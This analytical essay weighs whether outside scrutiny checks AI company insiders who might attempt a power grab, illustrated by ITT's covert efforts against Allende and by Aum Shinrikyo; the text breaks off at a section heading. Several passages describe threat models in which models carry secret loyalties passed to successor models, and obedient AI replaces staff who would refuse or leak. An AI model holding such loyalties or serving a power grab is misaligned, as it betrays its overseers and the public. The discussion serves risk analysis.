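# Does public scrutiny of large AI companies offset their insiders' head start in seizing power?

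## The insiders' head start and the scrutiny that comes with it

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable AI models or ones close to them. Researchers and some of the companies' own leaders have begun to ask whether someone in charge of such a company could use it for a power grab. A power grab is an attempt by one person or a small group to take control of a state, or of decisions that belong to it, without legitimate authority.

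Insiders are people with authority inside the company, above all a chief executive or founder, who could use its resources for personal ends. They have a head start over a rogue group, meaning a small private group with hostile aims and no large public company behind it, because the company already owns much of what a plot would need. Insiders also face scrutiny that a rogue group does not, meaning any examination by outsiders, or by employees who report to outsiders, that can lead to exposure or restraint. The dispute is over whether this scrutiny offsets the head start.

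The worry predates the companies' wealth. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) recounts that in 2017 two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to a third, Elon Musk, to oppose a structure that would let him "become a dictator" if he chose to. In 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an interview that power in the industry had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident". Fortune (2026) reported that this left him at least somewhat uncomfortable.

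### What the companies hold and what they lack

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists the actors he fears might use AI to seize or entrench power, in order of severity. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, then democracies that compete in AI, then non-democratic countries with large datacenters. He puts AI companies fourth, and admits that this is awkward for the head of one to say.

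He includes the companies because they have a head start. They control large datacenters, train the frontier models, know better than anyone how to use them, and in some cases reach tens or even hundreds of millions of people every day. But they have neither a state's legitimacy nor its infrastructure. Much of the work of building an AI autocracy would therefore be against the law for a company, or would at least look "exceedingly suspicious". He thinks a company could still do some of it, such as using its products to brainwash its own customers.

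Public suspicion restrains a company only if somebody outside can see what the company is doing. Amodei seems to accept this, since he says the governance of AI companies deserves a lot of scrutiny. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance is enough, because it is designed to protect shareholders and prevent ordinary abuses such as fraud. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let single individuals use large amounts of computing power unaccountably, and not to use their products as propaganda for themselves. The promises alone would not force companies to comply, but they would make violations easier to recognise.

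The value of the insiders' head start depends on how much human work AI can do. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that a billionaire who wants more people on a project today has to find them, fit them to jobs and get them to agree, and that organisations stop working well above a certain size. With capable enough AI, the billionaire could instead pay to run more copies of a model, up to the limit of the available computing power. Hadshar expects companies and states to keep the best models to themselves, so a rogue group would have less money to spend and worse AI labour to spend it on.

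There is some precedent for firms outgrowing the state around them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a later 2026 essay, Amodei mentions the East India Company and the American Gilded Age, and worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

### Who watches, and what they can compel

Those who watch a large AI company differ widely in what they see and what they can force it to do.

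- Securities regulators, in the United States the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), read what a company files, beginning with the prospectus (Form S-1) it must file before first selling shares to the public, and they can demand records and sue over filings that misstate or omit material information, which is information a reasonable investor would consider important in deciding whether to buy or sell.
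- Investors see the accounts and whatever else they have bargained for, and they can withhold money or vote against directors, unless a founder's special shares outvote them.
- Competition authorities can demand internal documents about mergers and partnerships and go to court to block or undo a deal.
- Reporters see what sources show them and what they dig out of public records, and they can compel nothing.
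- Employees see the work itself, usually before anyone else does, and while they cannot compel the company either, they can refuse, resign, or take what they know to a regulator or a reporter.
- Courts see only the disputes that someone brings, but within those a judge can order a company to produce its emails, put its executives under oath and forbid them to go on with a plan.
- Legislators can summon executives and subpoena documents through their committees, and they can change the law.

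Hardly any of these watchers has the job of looking for a power grab. The SEC investigates whether companies mislead investors, and competition authorities investigate harm to competition. Either might discover a plot, but only by accident.

Newer AI laws come only slightly closer to addressing this risk. Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, on the principle that developers should disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical safety incidents. Amodei now wants to add compulsory testing by qualified third parties and to let the government block a model's release. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers, but not a chief executive trying to seize state power. For that he looks to regulation in general and to separation of power inside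 the companies, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

### Whether being watched is enough

History supports the optimistic view. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of a podcast about AI risk, Davidson, a colleague of Hadshar's at Forethought, could not name an arms manufacturer that had staged a coup, even though these companies own fighter jets and missiles. He offered two reasons. Weapons need soldiers to operate them, and those soldiers are trained by the armed forces and have a strong commitment to the rule of law. Governments also buy from several manufacturers, all of which would have to collude. Companies have arranged coups abroad, most famously in the "banana republics", where a fruit company got the military coup it wanted. Davidson thinks such cases are rare, and they normally involved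 rich American firms in very poor countries.

Large projects also need large staffs. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an article by Hadshar, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon. The leaders of such an undertaking have to convince those people that it is good, or at least acceptable. Any one of them may also talk. (Headcount guarantees nothing here, since the Manhattan Project largely stayed out of the newspapers until Hiroshima.)

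Exposure ought to be especially damaging to a coup. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, whose thesis is that a military coup succeeds by creating a shared expectation that it will succeed. Officers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side. So the plotters capture the radio station and announce that they have already won, and officers who hear no contradiction come to believe it. A tenth of the army can succeed this way against a majority who would have resisted if each had known that the others felt the same way. Scrutiny that makes a plot public knowledge beforehand gives that majority the information it would otherwise lack, whereas a warning known only to a few officials would not.

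Davidson, Hadshar and their colleague Lukas Finnveden made the opposing case in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report that Davidson discussed with AXRP. People who try to centralise power today must rely on many others, some of whom have ethical standards, so they need a story that supporters can rally behind. AI systems that follow instructions could replace those supporters, including any employee who would have refused or called a reporter. AI also undoes both of Davidson's reasons why arms makers don't seize power, because autonomous weapons need no soldiers and, if only one to three companies have the most powerful AI, few or no rivals have to join the plot.

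Insiders could also give models secret loyalties. A model has a secret loyalty if it appears to behave as intended while furthering a particular person's interests. In Hadshar's example from the 80,000 Hours interview, a chief executive tells the company's AI systems to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models, which builds it into its own successors, and so on. The company sells the models to the government and the armed forces. At a moment the executive chooses, the models obey the executive, or merely ignore certain orders from everyone else. Buyers could test for this, but if one supplier is far ahead, only its own systems may be capable enough to do the testing. Davidson thinks it would be enough for 10% of the arsenal to be disloyal, if the other 90% default to inaction in a constitutional crisis.

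Capabilities can stay out of sight too. Companies already practise internal deployment, which means using an AI model for their own work, often before or without releasing it publicly. Outsiders who judge a company by its products may therefore be judging it by older models than the ones it uses internally. Its leaders also have a motive to keep outsiders uninformed. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) summarised one of Amodei's warnings as being that so much power and money will tempt them to play down risks and hide red flags. Davidson is less sure how much exclusive access to a superior model would help a plotter who had no other advantage. He says the most obvious use for it is advice on how to get loyal systems installed elsewhere.

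None of this has happened, and Davidson calls the corporate version more speculative than a coup by a head of state because it has no precedent. The argument is also weaker for insiders than for presidents in one respect. A president can say openly that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, and some lawyers would agree. A chief executive who said that the army's drones should obey the company would quickly be forced out. Insiders therefore depend on concealment much more than officials do, and scrutiny is good at exposing secrets. The hard question is whether it can still do so when the secret is inside a model and few people know about it.

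Zershaaneh Qureshi raised the broadest objection to the pessimists while interviewing Hadshar for 80,000 Hours. Almost nobody wants a power grab, Qureshi argued. The public would lose by it, as would most of today's rich and powerful and everyone at the AI companies that are not in the lead. Old institutions also exist to prevent one, so Qureshi asked why the vast majority wouldn't win.

Hadshar grants the premise about what people want, but argues that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and that vast quantities of AI labour might bypass them. Events could move too fast for institutions to respond. People could also fail to understand what was happening, because of the pace, because the powerful had better AI tools for making sense of it, or because someone was deliberately confusing them. Elites would be arguing about wars, unemployment and the rights of AI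 systems. They would find it hard to learn who had the best models or the most computing power, and hard to tell ordinary corruption from a permanent loss of power. Some would choose wealth over resistance, since enormous returns to capital could make anyone with capital very rich. Hadshar also says elites have a poor record of protecting their own interests, citing their divided response to existential risk.

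She also concedes that she would expect human institutions to respond in time if change continued at business-as-usual speed, though she doesn't find that speed plausible. She thinks one company could build a robot army rapidly and in secret only with a large intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems very quickly. Other routes to power, such as a head of state making military AI personally loyal, don't require one. A reader who expects slower progress should therefore worry less about the most dramatic corporate plots, but roughly as much as before about the danger from officials.

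### Notice, understand, act

Hadshar writes in an article for 80,000 Hours that voters, civil society and the media will fight hard to keep their power if they can tell what is going on. Given that condition and her point about speed, we can test public scrutiny by asking whether outsiders can notice that something has happened, understand what it means, and act while they can still change the result.

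Each part of scrutiny can fail by itself. A regulator may miss the importance of a truthful document, and a reporter who understands it may have no power to stop anything. Timing affects every part, and the key measure is the delay to exposure, the time between an act and its discovery by outsiders with the power to respond. If a plan becomes irreversible after six months and the delay to exposure is five, a court has one month to act, which is rarely enough.

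The failures also compound. If outsiders notice four in five plots, understand four in five of those they notice, and act in time against four in five of those they understand, they stop only about 51% of plots.

Hadshar's article warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for government officials to do so.

Scrutiny can also work by deterrence, since an insider who expects to be exposed and then imprisoned or ruined may never try to seize power. Deterrence depends on what insiders believe about those watching them, so a regulator with a fearsome reputation but mediocre tools might deter them quite well for a time. Doubts about the technology could have a similar effect. An insider who suspects that the AI is misaligned, meaning that it does not reliably pursue the goals its makers intended, has reason to fear that it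 would act against them.

### How much scrutiny would break even

Some arithmetic shows how much the watchers would have to do for the optimistic view to be right. The quantities are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them.

Suppose a rogue group that nobody interferes with succeeds with probability *p*, and insiders whom nobody interferes with are *k* times as likely to succeed, so their probability is *kp*. If scrutiny stops a share *s* of the insiders' attempts, their chance falls to *kp*(1 − *s*). Setting that equal to *p* gives

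*s* = 1 − 1/*k*.

To equalise the odds, scrutiny must stop half of the insiders' attempts if *k* = 2 and 90% if *k* = 10. For example, if rogue groups succeed twice in a hundred attempts and insiders would succeed twenty times (*k* = 10), scrutiny must reduce the insiders' successes to two.

Rogue groups do not operate undisturbed, of course. Police and intelligence services look for them. If the authorities stop a share *r* of the rogue group's attempts, its chance falls to *p*(1 − *r*), and the break-even share for insiders rises to

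*s* = 1 − (1 − *r*)/*k*.

| Insiders' advantage (*k*) | Nobody stops rogue groups (*r* = 0) | Authorities stop half (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 95% |
| 100 | 99% | 99.5% |

Oversight that gets each stage right 80% of the time roughly offsets a twofold insider advantage, provided that rogue groups are never stopped. Offsetting a tenfold advantage would mean stopping 90% of insiders' attempts, and outsiders would have to get each stage right about 97% of the time to do that. Ordinary good oversight therefore falls well short if the head start is close to tenfold.

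The formula assumes that the plots scrutiny stops were as likely to succeed as the ones it misses, which overstates how much scrutiny helps. Suppose insiders attempt 100 plots. Fifty are careful and have a 40% chance of success each, and fifty are too clumsy to succeed, so the average chance is 20%. If scrutiny stops all the clumsy plots and none of the careful ones, it has stopped half of the attempts, but the expected number of successes is still 20.

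The table leaves out deterrence, which would strengthen the optimists' case. The share *s* counts only actual attempts, so it does not include the benefit if fear of exposure keeps nine in ten insiders from trying.

The number of possible plotters is also missing, and including it could favor either side. Leading AI companies have very few people at the top, while rogue groups can form anywhere. If rogue groups make ten attempts for every one by insiders, and *k* is 10, the two produce the same number of successes even without any scrutiny. But rogue groups bent on mass killing, at least, may find few recruits. Comparing coups with AI-assisted biological attacks, Davidson told AXRP that very many people want more power and that many of them will by default control a lot of AI, while few people want to see everyone dead.

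Finally, the sum assumes that a watcher could lawfully stop every attempt. But a company can legally sell AI systems to ministries, pay lobbyists and fund candidates. It can also press for safety rules that suit it. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules or officials meant to restrain it towards its own interest. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, predicts that Amodei's proposals would have this result. Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours uses an invented case to show how far the lawful route might lead. A company called Apex AI wins three of nine seats on a government council and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Within a few years its executives are strong enough to take over the council by force, but they don't do so because their systems already draft most of the proposals and evaluate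 the options.

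## ITT in Chile, 1970 to 1973: a closely watched company that tried to block a president

International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT) faced nearly every kind of scrutiny that a leading AI company faces now. It was the eleventh-largest corporation in the United States, and it answered to shareholders and the SEC. The Justice Department had been suing it over three mergers since 1969. Its chief executive, Harold Geneen, had appeared on the cover of Time. In July 1970, Geneen still offered the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) money to stop Salvador Allende, a Marxist, from becoming president of Chile, and the public didn't find out until twenty months later.

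ITT attempted a limited kind of power grab. Geneen didn't want to govern Chile, but his company secretly tried to make the choice of president for Chilean voters and their Congress, to whom it belonged.

### ITT's offers

ITT owned the Chilean Telephone Company, which was one of its biggest earners abroad according to *ITT in Chile*, an April 1972 article. It also assembled telephone equipment, printed directories and ran hotels there. Allende's politics threatened these holdings. The US government had guaranteed ITT's investment, so American taxpayers could lose money too, and Geneen treated that as a reason for Washington to get involved in the election.

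ITT had easy access to the CIA because John McCone, a former director of the agency, sat on its board. McCone telephoned the then director, Richard Helms, and on 16 July Geneen met William Broe, who ran the CIA's Western Hemisphere division. The CIA's account of the meeting is in a file that Raymond Warren, head of its Latin America division, sent to the director in 1978. Geneen told Broe that ITT had decided to back Jorge Alessandri, the conservative candidate, and asked whether the CIA would collect money from ITT and other American firms and pass it on. The CIA refused, but it agreed to look into other ways of getting funds into Chile, and until the election it advised ITT on where and how to spend its own money. The Harvard Crimson's *The Discreet Lies of ITT* puts the company's secret payments to Allende's right-wing opponents that autumn at about $350,000.

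Allende came first on 4 September with 36.6% of the vote, against 35.3% for Alessandri. Since nobody had a majority, the Chilean Congress had to choose between the two on 24 October, so Allende's enemies had fifty days to stop him. ITT offered the US government $1 million, but its executives never agreed on what the money was for. According to a cable that the CIA sent Helms in March 1973, McCone had just told senators that the offer was meant to help Allende's opponents before the congressional vote. A day later Edward Gerrity, ITT's senior vice president for corporate relations, told them the money was for low-cost housing and agriculture, to win Allende's friendship.

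By the end of September the CIA was seeking ITT's help. On 29 September the 40 Committee, the interdepartmental group that approved covert operations, decided to put economic pressure on Chile with the help of American companies. Broe took Gerrity suggestions for causing economic trouble there. The 1 October entry in the CIA's *Track II* (1970) log records the division chief contacting a senior ITT man in New York about the "economic aspects of denying Allende's presidency". The CIA later insisted that ITT had started the conversation about helping Alessandri, which is true of July but omits the CIA's own approaches to ITT that autumn.

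It is less clear that any of this hurt the Chilean economy. McCone testified that the CIA's staff had a "shopping list" of ideas that Helms never approved. An article in *Chile: the balanced view*, a collection about the Allende years, argues that there is no substantial evidence that anyone engineered an economic crisis in 1970.

### What Washington and the Chileans did themselves

ITT's role is easy to overstate, because the US government had opposed Allende for years. It put some $3 million behind his main opponent in the 1964 election, six years before Geneen met Broe. *Backchannel Message From the Ambassador to Chile (Korry)* reports that a senior State Department official argued against American involvement in January 1970. The 40 Committee still approved $125,000 in March for what it called spoiling operations against Allende's coalition, and later added $300,000 for propaganda. Minutes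 published by the National Security Archive (2014) show that by 19 August Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, was asking for a precise plan of what to do if Allende won. On 15 September Nixon ordered the CIA to keep Allende out of office, without telling other departments.

Following that order, the CIA contacted two groups of Chilean officers who planned to kidnap General René Schneider, the army's commander, because he stood in the way of a coup. By its own account, the agency broke off contact with one group, led by the retired general Roberto Viaux, on 18 October and gave weapons to the other on 22 October. Viaux's men tried to kidnap Schneider that same day and fatally shot him when he resisted. The CIA's account does not connect ITT with the shooting.

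Chileans also decided the outcome. President Eduardo Frei explored a military intervention but, as the CIA complained in its log, could not bring himself to trigger one. His own party, the Christian Democrats, then voted for Allende, who won in Congress by 153 votes to 35. Public scrutiny played no part in ITT's failure, since the public knew nothing about the plan.

### The leak

On 29 February 1972 the columnist Jack Anderson published a memo by an ITT lobbyist about the company's merger cases. About three weeks later he published ITT papers on Chile, dated September to November 1970. By 23 March the New York Times was reporting the accusation that ITT had tried to influence American policy in Latin America. According to Archivo Chile, the papers included reports by two ITT public relations men, Hal Hendrix and Robert Berrellez, on their contacts with the Chilean right and on plans to keep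 Allende from power.

ITT was exposed 616 days after Geneen met with Broe. It had needed secrecy for only the first hundred of those days, until the vote in Congress.

The effect in Chile was immediate. The government and ITT had still been negotiating over the telephone company, and on 8 March the government had drawn up terms for buying ITT's share, according to the Archivo Nacional's *Negociaciones Gobierno de Chile con ITT*. La Nación (1972) printed the secret papers in Santiago on 4 April. Allende then announced that he would ask Congress to nationalise the telephone company, which Time's *ITT's Big Conglomerate of Troubles* valued at $222 million. Hendrix heard that Allende might even want Congress to refuse, because he could then call a plebiscite about ITT that he could not possibly lose.

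Hendrix described ITT's reaction to a CIA officer over breakfast on 11 May 1972. The officer's notes, *Meeting with Hal Hendrix, 11 May 1972* (1972), are in The Black Vault's online collection of declassified records. ITT had about 500 documents on Chile and had not yet given any to the Senate. Three of them showed that it had funded political activity there, and the company had first hoped to hand those three to the CIA for safekeeping. It could not destroy them because at least four young lawyers in its New York office had read them, and one had threatened to blow the whistle when the chief lawyer tried to transfer him. So ITT's lawyers were deleting the names of Chileans from all 500, although Hendrix admitted that this could not hide the purpose of the money.

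While in New York, Hendrix also intended to ask his superiors about resuming payments to a group around the Chilean publisher Agustín Edwards. Berrellez had been unable to deposit a second $100,000 for the group. ITT's correspondence had become public seven weeks earlier, and although the exposure may have deterred the company from further involvement in Chilean politics, it had not deterred Hendrix.

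### The hearings and the coup

Senator Frank Church's Subcommittee on Multinational Corporations held hearings on the case from 20 March to 2 April 1973, a year after the leak, though its parent committee already had a staff paper on ITT in April 1972. Senators could question executives under oath and ask one witness about another's answers, which is how the contradiction between McCone and Gerrity came out. A CIA officer who read the transcripts thought Gerrity and William Merriam, the head of ITT's Washington office, were the most evasive and stumbling witnesses (CIA, *Text of Senate ITT Hearings 20, 21 and 22 March 1973*, 1973). Few senators believed Hendrix's explanation of where he had learned that the American ambassador had a "green light" to act.

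In its June 1973 report, *The International Telephone and Telegraph Company and Chile, 1970-71*, the subcommittee concluded that ITT's top executives had tried to draw the CIA into a secret scheme to decide the election, but it could not establish that ITT had paid anyone. Peter Kornbluh, a historian of the affair quoted in *40 Years After CIA and ITT's 1973 Coup* (2014), writes that the CIA conspired with ITT officers to deceive the senators. Hendrix's breakfast conversation at least partly supports this, because he said that an ITT vice president had already discussed with the agency what each might say at the hearings.

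Helms misled the senators too. Jack Blum, who investigated ITT for them, recalls in the Tax Justice Network's *The Corruption Diaries* (2024) that he asked Helms in a closed session whether the CIA had been involved, and that Helms denied it.

On 11 September 1973, about three months after the report, the Chilean armed forces overthrew Allende, who died that day. General Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship lasted almost seventeen years. The hearings do not seem to have deterred the US government. The Harvard Crimson's *The New Evidence* notes that in August 1973 the 40 Committee authorised another $1 million for use against Allende. The coup came before anyone could carry out the plan.

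The extent of America's role in the coup is still disputed. In 1975 William Nelson, a CIA deputy director, told a later Senate inquiry, also chaired by Church and usually known as the Church Committee, that the agency "did not encourage or support" the coup. He said it had spent about $6 million since 1970 to keep opposition parties and newspapers alive, and he blamed Allende's economic policies. The committee concluded that claims that the United States was chiefly responsible for Allende's fall were false or at best half true. The Harvard Crimson's *Coverup in The Senate* (1975) called this a set of half-truths and omissions. It cited the committee's own evidence that three presidents had supported covert action against Allende and that American corporations had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars opposing him, some of it on a truckers' strike. Nelson had denied that the CIA supported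 the strikes, but companies could still have done so.

The two positions partly concern different things. A government can spend three years making another country harder to govern without ordering that country's generals to stage a coup, and Nelson's denial covers only the order. None of this evidence shows that ITT took part in the coup itself. ITT's provable role is limited to its offers and payments in 1970 and some later money for the Edwards group.

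### The antitrust settlement

ITT's other scandal began with antitrust suits in the United States. Richard McLaren, the Justice Department's head of antitrust, was worried about conglomerates, which buy firms in unrelated businesses. He thought they were taking over sound regional companies and handing their decisions to distant managers. ITT had bought or merged with more than a hundred firms between 1961 and 1968. McLaren sued over three more: the food service company Canteen, the fire alarm maker Grinnell, and Hartford Fire Insurance.

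Baker and Niefer give the fullest recent account in *Politics, Policy, and Antitrust*. McLaren argued, among other things, that a merger could be illegal because it added to the concentration of the whole economy, even if the two firms had never competed. The courts wanted proof of harm in a particular market. They dismissed the Grinnell case at the end of 1970 and the Canteen case in July 1971, and by then the Hartford case had still not come to trial.

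McLaren wanted to take the Grinnell case to the Supreme Court. ITT had failed to talk Richard Kleindienst, the deputy attorney general, into dropping the suits, so in the spring of 1971 it went to the White House. On 19 April Nixon called Kleindienst. "The order is to leave the god damn thing alone," he said, according to the Nixon Library transcript of the tape, and he threatened to have McLaren out within an hour. Kleindienst told John Mitchell, the attorney general, that he would rather resign. A few days later Mitchell reported that the president no longer objected.

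The department filed its appeal on 17 May but never completed it. McLaren proposed a compromise on 17 June and settled all three cases that summer. ITT had to sell Canteen and Grinnell's fire protection business, and it accepted limits on future acquisitions. It could keep Hartford, the company it most wanted, if it gave up three others, including the car rental firm Avis.

In the same months, ITT pledged up to $400,000 towards the Republican convention of 1972. Time's *The ITT Controversy Revisited* quotes a memo of 25 June 1971 in which Dita Beard, ITT's chief lobbyist, told Merriam that this "noble commitment" had gone a long way towards getting the mergers settled as Geneen wanted. Anderson published this memo. According to Nader's *Bearding the Beast*, an anonymous whistleblower at ITT had mailed it to him.

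The column came out five days after a Senate committee approved Kleindienst as the next attorney general. He asked for new hearings to clear his name, and they lasted 21 days. Beard left for Denver, where senators questioned her in a hospital room. She claimed the memo was a forgery. According to the reference article *ITT Affair*, the White House pressed the FBI to agree, and the FBI refused. The Senate confirmed Kleindienst in June 1972 by 64 votes to 19. He had never mentioned Nixon's call, and the public did not learn of it until late 1973, two and a half years after Nixon made it.

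Investigators proved that ITT pledged the money, that Nixon ordered the department to drop the case, and that Kleindienst withheld this from the Senate. They did not prove that the pledge bought the settlement. Baker and Niefer think it probably didn't. Their best evidence is the terms, which were surprisingly hard on ITT given that the government had lost twice in court. The solicitor general, who would have argued the appeal, testified that he expected to lose all three cases. A federal court looked at the settlement again in 1972 and found no sign of bad faith. (Baker worked under McLaren and is frank about admiring him, but the court's finding doesn't depend on that.)

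Others find the timing harder to excuse. In May 1971 John Ehrlichman, a senior Nixon aide, wrote to Mitchell about "agreed-upon ends" in the ITT case. McLaren said an outside analyst's report had convinced him that breaking up the Hartford merger would damage the economy, but the analyst then testified that his report did not justify that conclusion. According to a History Commons timeline, Nixon told aides that Kleindienst had "cut a deal with ITT" and that they should get more money out of the company.

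McLaren may well have settled on the merits without knowing of the pledge, and people at the White House may well have believed that ITT owed them something for the settlement, or been content to let ITT think so. That would be a bad way to run a government, but it wouldn't prove that money changed the terms.

### What being watched changed

Of those watching ITT, the Justice Department's lawyers had the strongest legal powers, but they spent two years studying the company's acquisitions. Evidence about fire alarms would never have led them to ITT's activities in Chile. The merger cases did eventually lead to the discovery of those activities, but only by accident. According to Blum, the Beard memo prompted the Senate's interest, and many more ITT documents then turned up, some of them about Chile.

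The people who knew about ITT's plan for Chile in time to respond worked for the government. Geneen told the CIA himself, so read literally, the delay to exposure was zero, because an outsider with ample power to respond knew from the first day. But the CIA objected only to carrying the money, not to the aim. This wasn't regulatory capture, because the officials already wanted what ITT wanted. The delay should be measured until someone willing to object finds out, which took the 616 days for Geneen's offer. The $350,000 stayed hidden even longer, until the Church Committee's evidence about corporate money came out in December 1975, five years after the payments.

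An AI company that lacked the powers of a state might try, as ITT did, to get a government to use its powers on the company's behalf. That government would then be the company's partner as well as one of its watchers.

Outsiders without legal powers did rather better at noticing. Reuben Robertson, an associate of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, wrote to the Justice Department in 1971 to ask whether the settlement had anything to do with ITT's gift to the Republicans. Time's *The ITT Affair* dates McLaren's reply, a flat denial, to 22 September, five months before Anderson's column. Robertson had noticed the right thing within weeks of the settlement, and could do nothing with the answer he got. (At the hearings McLaren and Kleindienst both said they had first heard of the gift in December. Neither could remember the letters.)

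Employees mattered most in exposing ITT. One of them sent Anderson the Beard memo, and a young lawyer's threat kept three incriminating papers out of the shredder. Neither could have done this without reading documents that ITT would rather they hadn't seen, but ITT needed people to write, file and read them. Davidson, Hadshar and Finnveden argue that obedient AI systems could take over such work. A company that used them to run an operation like ITT's in Chile would have no employees in a position to leak a memo or save papers from the shredder.

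Disclosure came too late to affect the 1970 vote, and it prevented neither the August 1973 authorisation nor the coup. It did end ITT's hopes of selling its telephone company on friendly terms. It also helped bring about the investigations of 1975. Progreso Weekly's *The CIA-in-Chile scandal at 50* describes how Congress then tightened its oversight of CIA operations. The new laws restrained the agency but not companies like ITT.

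The penalties were light:

- Kleindienst pleaded guilty in 1974 to a misdemeanour for his incomplete testimony. The judge fined him $100 and suspended a 30-day sentence. Three members of the special prosecutor's ITT team had wanted a felony charge and resigned in protest.
- Helms pleaded no contest in 1977 to two misdemeanours over his own testimony, and received a $2,000 fine and a suspended sentence.
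- Hendrix pleaded guilty in 1976 to a misdemeanour, withholding information from the senators.
- Prosecutors charged Gerrity and Berrellez in 1978 over their testimony, then dropped both cases the next year because trials risked exposing government secrets.

All of these cases, including the two that prosecutors dropped, concerned what people told the Senate afterwards. Nobody went to prison for trying to choose Chile's president, and Geneen went on running ITT for years.

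### Record of the case

| | Chile plan | Antitrust settlement |
|---|---|---|
| What ITT or officials did or hid | Offered the CIA money to block Allende and secretly paid his opponents about $350,000 | ITT pledged up to $400,000 to the Republican convention during merger talks; Nixon ordered the case dropped |
| Delay to exposure | 616 days for the first offer; about five years for the payments | Eight months for the Beard memo; two and a half years for Nixon's order |
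| Who revealed it | Anderson, from leaked company papers; later, Senate investigators | Anderson, from a memo sent by an ITT whistleblower; later, the Watergate inquiries |
| What followed | Allende moved to nationalise ITT's telephone company; Senate hearings; minor convictions for misleading senators; tighter oversight of the CIA | Kleindienst's confirmation, then his misdemeanour plea; the settlement stood |

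## Aum Shinrikyo, 1987 to 1995: an armed group that officials left alone

A rogue group's supposed advantage over a company like ITT is that nobody is watching it. The obvious test case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing 14 people and injuring more than 6,000. They had murdered a lawyer and his family more than five years earlier, and police had still arrested nobody for it.

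Aum went unpunished for years even though parents, neighbours, lawyers and several police forces had noticed it. The officials who could have stopped it were slow to understand what they were seeing and took even longer to act.

### A rich sect with its own ministries

Shoko Asahara, a former yoga teacher, founded Aum in 1987. American investigators went to Japan after the attack, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) reports that the group had less than $4.3 million in 1989 and, by Japanese government estimates, about $1 billion six years later. Hughes (1998), in *Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, the Changing Nature of Terrorism*, gives a peak of only about $200 million, which would still make Aum very rich for a group of this kind.

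Members who wanted to reach a higher state of consciousness gave Aum everything they owned. Aum also charged $10,000 a month to rent headgear meant to match the wearer's brain waves to Asahara's, and it ran computer shops, noodle restaurants and a babysitting firm. One community reportedly paid it $9.2 million to leave.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations heard estimates that Aum had 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide, most of them in Russia. Aum claimed 10,000 in 1992. *Globally Aum* (Reader, 2012) calls it one of Japan's smaller and less successful new religions. Only an inner circle knew about the crimes. Aum's recruits included physicists, doctors and a former researcher at the national space agency, and its chief chemist reportedly joined because its laboratories were better than his university's. Asahara organised the group into 24 bodies modelled on the Japanese government,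 including a secretariat under his 11-year-old daughter.

Asahara first tried elections, standing for parliament with 24 followers in February 1990. All of them lost badly. He got about 1,700 of some 500,000 votes, fewer than he had followers, according to former members. Aum then turned away from ordinary politics. In June 1994 it announced its own government, with Asahara as "sacred ruler", according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*.

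Observers disagree about how seriously Aum meant to take over Japan. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that its leaders would kill hundreds of thousands of people to become the supreme power there. Hughes finds a political motive harder to establish, because one sarin attack was aimed at judges in a land dispute and the other was a desperate attempt to distract the police. A legal scholar cited in Mullins's *The Political and Legal Response to Aum-Related Violence in Japan* thinks Aum was mainly trying to protect its legal status. These accounts are compatible, since a group can want to rule a country while spending most of its time fending off the police.

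### Why officials kept away

In August 1989 the Tokyo government registered Aum as a religious corporation, after members had picketed the responsible office and allegedly lobbied local politicians to press for approval. Registration brought large tax breaks. It also discouraged oversight, because the authorities could not investigate a registered group's religious activities, and officials treated nearly everything such a group did as religious. The postwar law was meant to prevent a repeat of Japan's persecution of religious groups before and during the Second World War.

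Aum members murdered the lawyer, Tsutsumi Sakamoto, less than three months after the group's registration. Experts told the Senate staff that registration had made Aum confident enough to commit the murder, and that the lack of any response then encouraged worse crimes.

Officials left Aum alone largely out of habit. Police could always investigate a religious group for ordinary crimes, and the law had not changed when they finally raided Aum. Their warrant was for a kidnapping, according to *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of a 2025 book by the police official Takashi Kakimi.

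According to Hughes, the Public Security Investigation Agency had spent the Cold War watching communists and had no section for religious groups before April 1995. The police admitted in 1996 that their system for gathering information on such groups had been insufficient. After the first sarin attack, the press received anonymous letters that accused Aum of its crimes and included details that seemed to come from inside the group. Some Japanese commentators therefore suspect that the security police knew more than they admitted, but Hughes doesn't settle the question.

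Foreign agencies hardly looked at Aum. It operated openly in seven countries on four continents, but former White House officials quoted by Reader recalled that nobody in the US administration had heard of it before the subway attack. Aum was famous in Japan, however. A journalism professor quoted in CESNUR's *Aum Shinri-kyon* remembers Asahara's books piled up in university bookshops and audiences naming him among the speakers they most wanted to hear.

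Aum also made it dangerous to oppose the group. Members' relatives who formed support groups complained of assaults and harassment, and Sakamoto had represented many of them. In January 1995 a member attacked the head of the victims' association, who barely survived. When landowners in Matsumoto sued Aum for fraud, the group tried to kill the three judges before they could rule. The judges had still not delivered their verdict when the Senate staff visited Japan more than a year later.

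### The warnings

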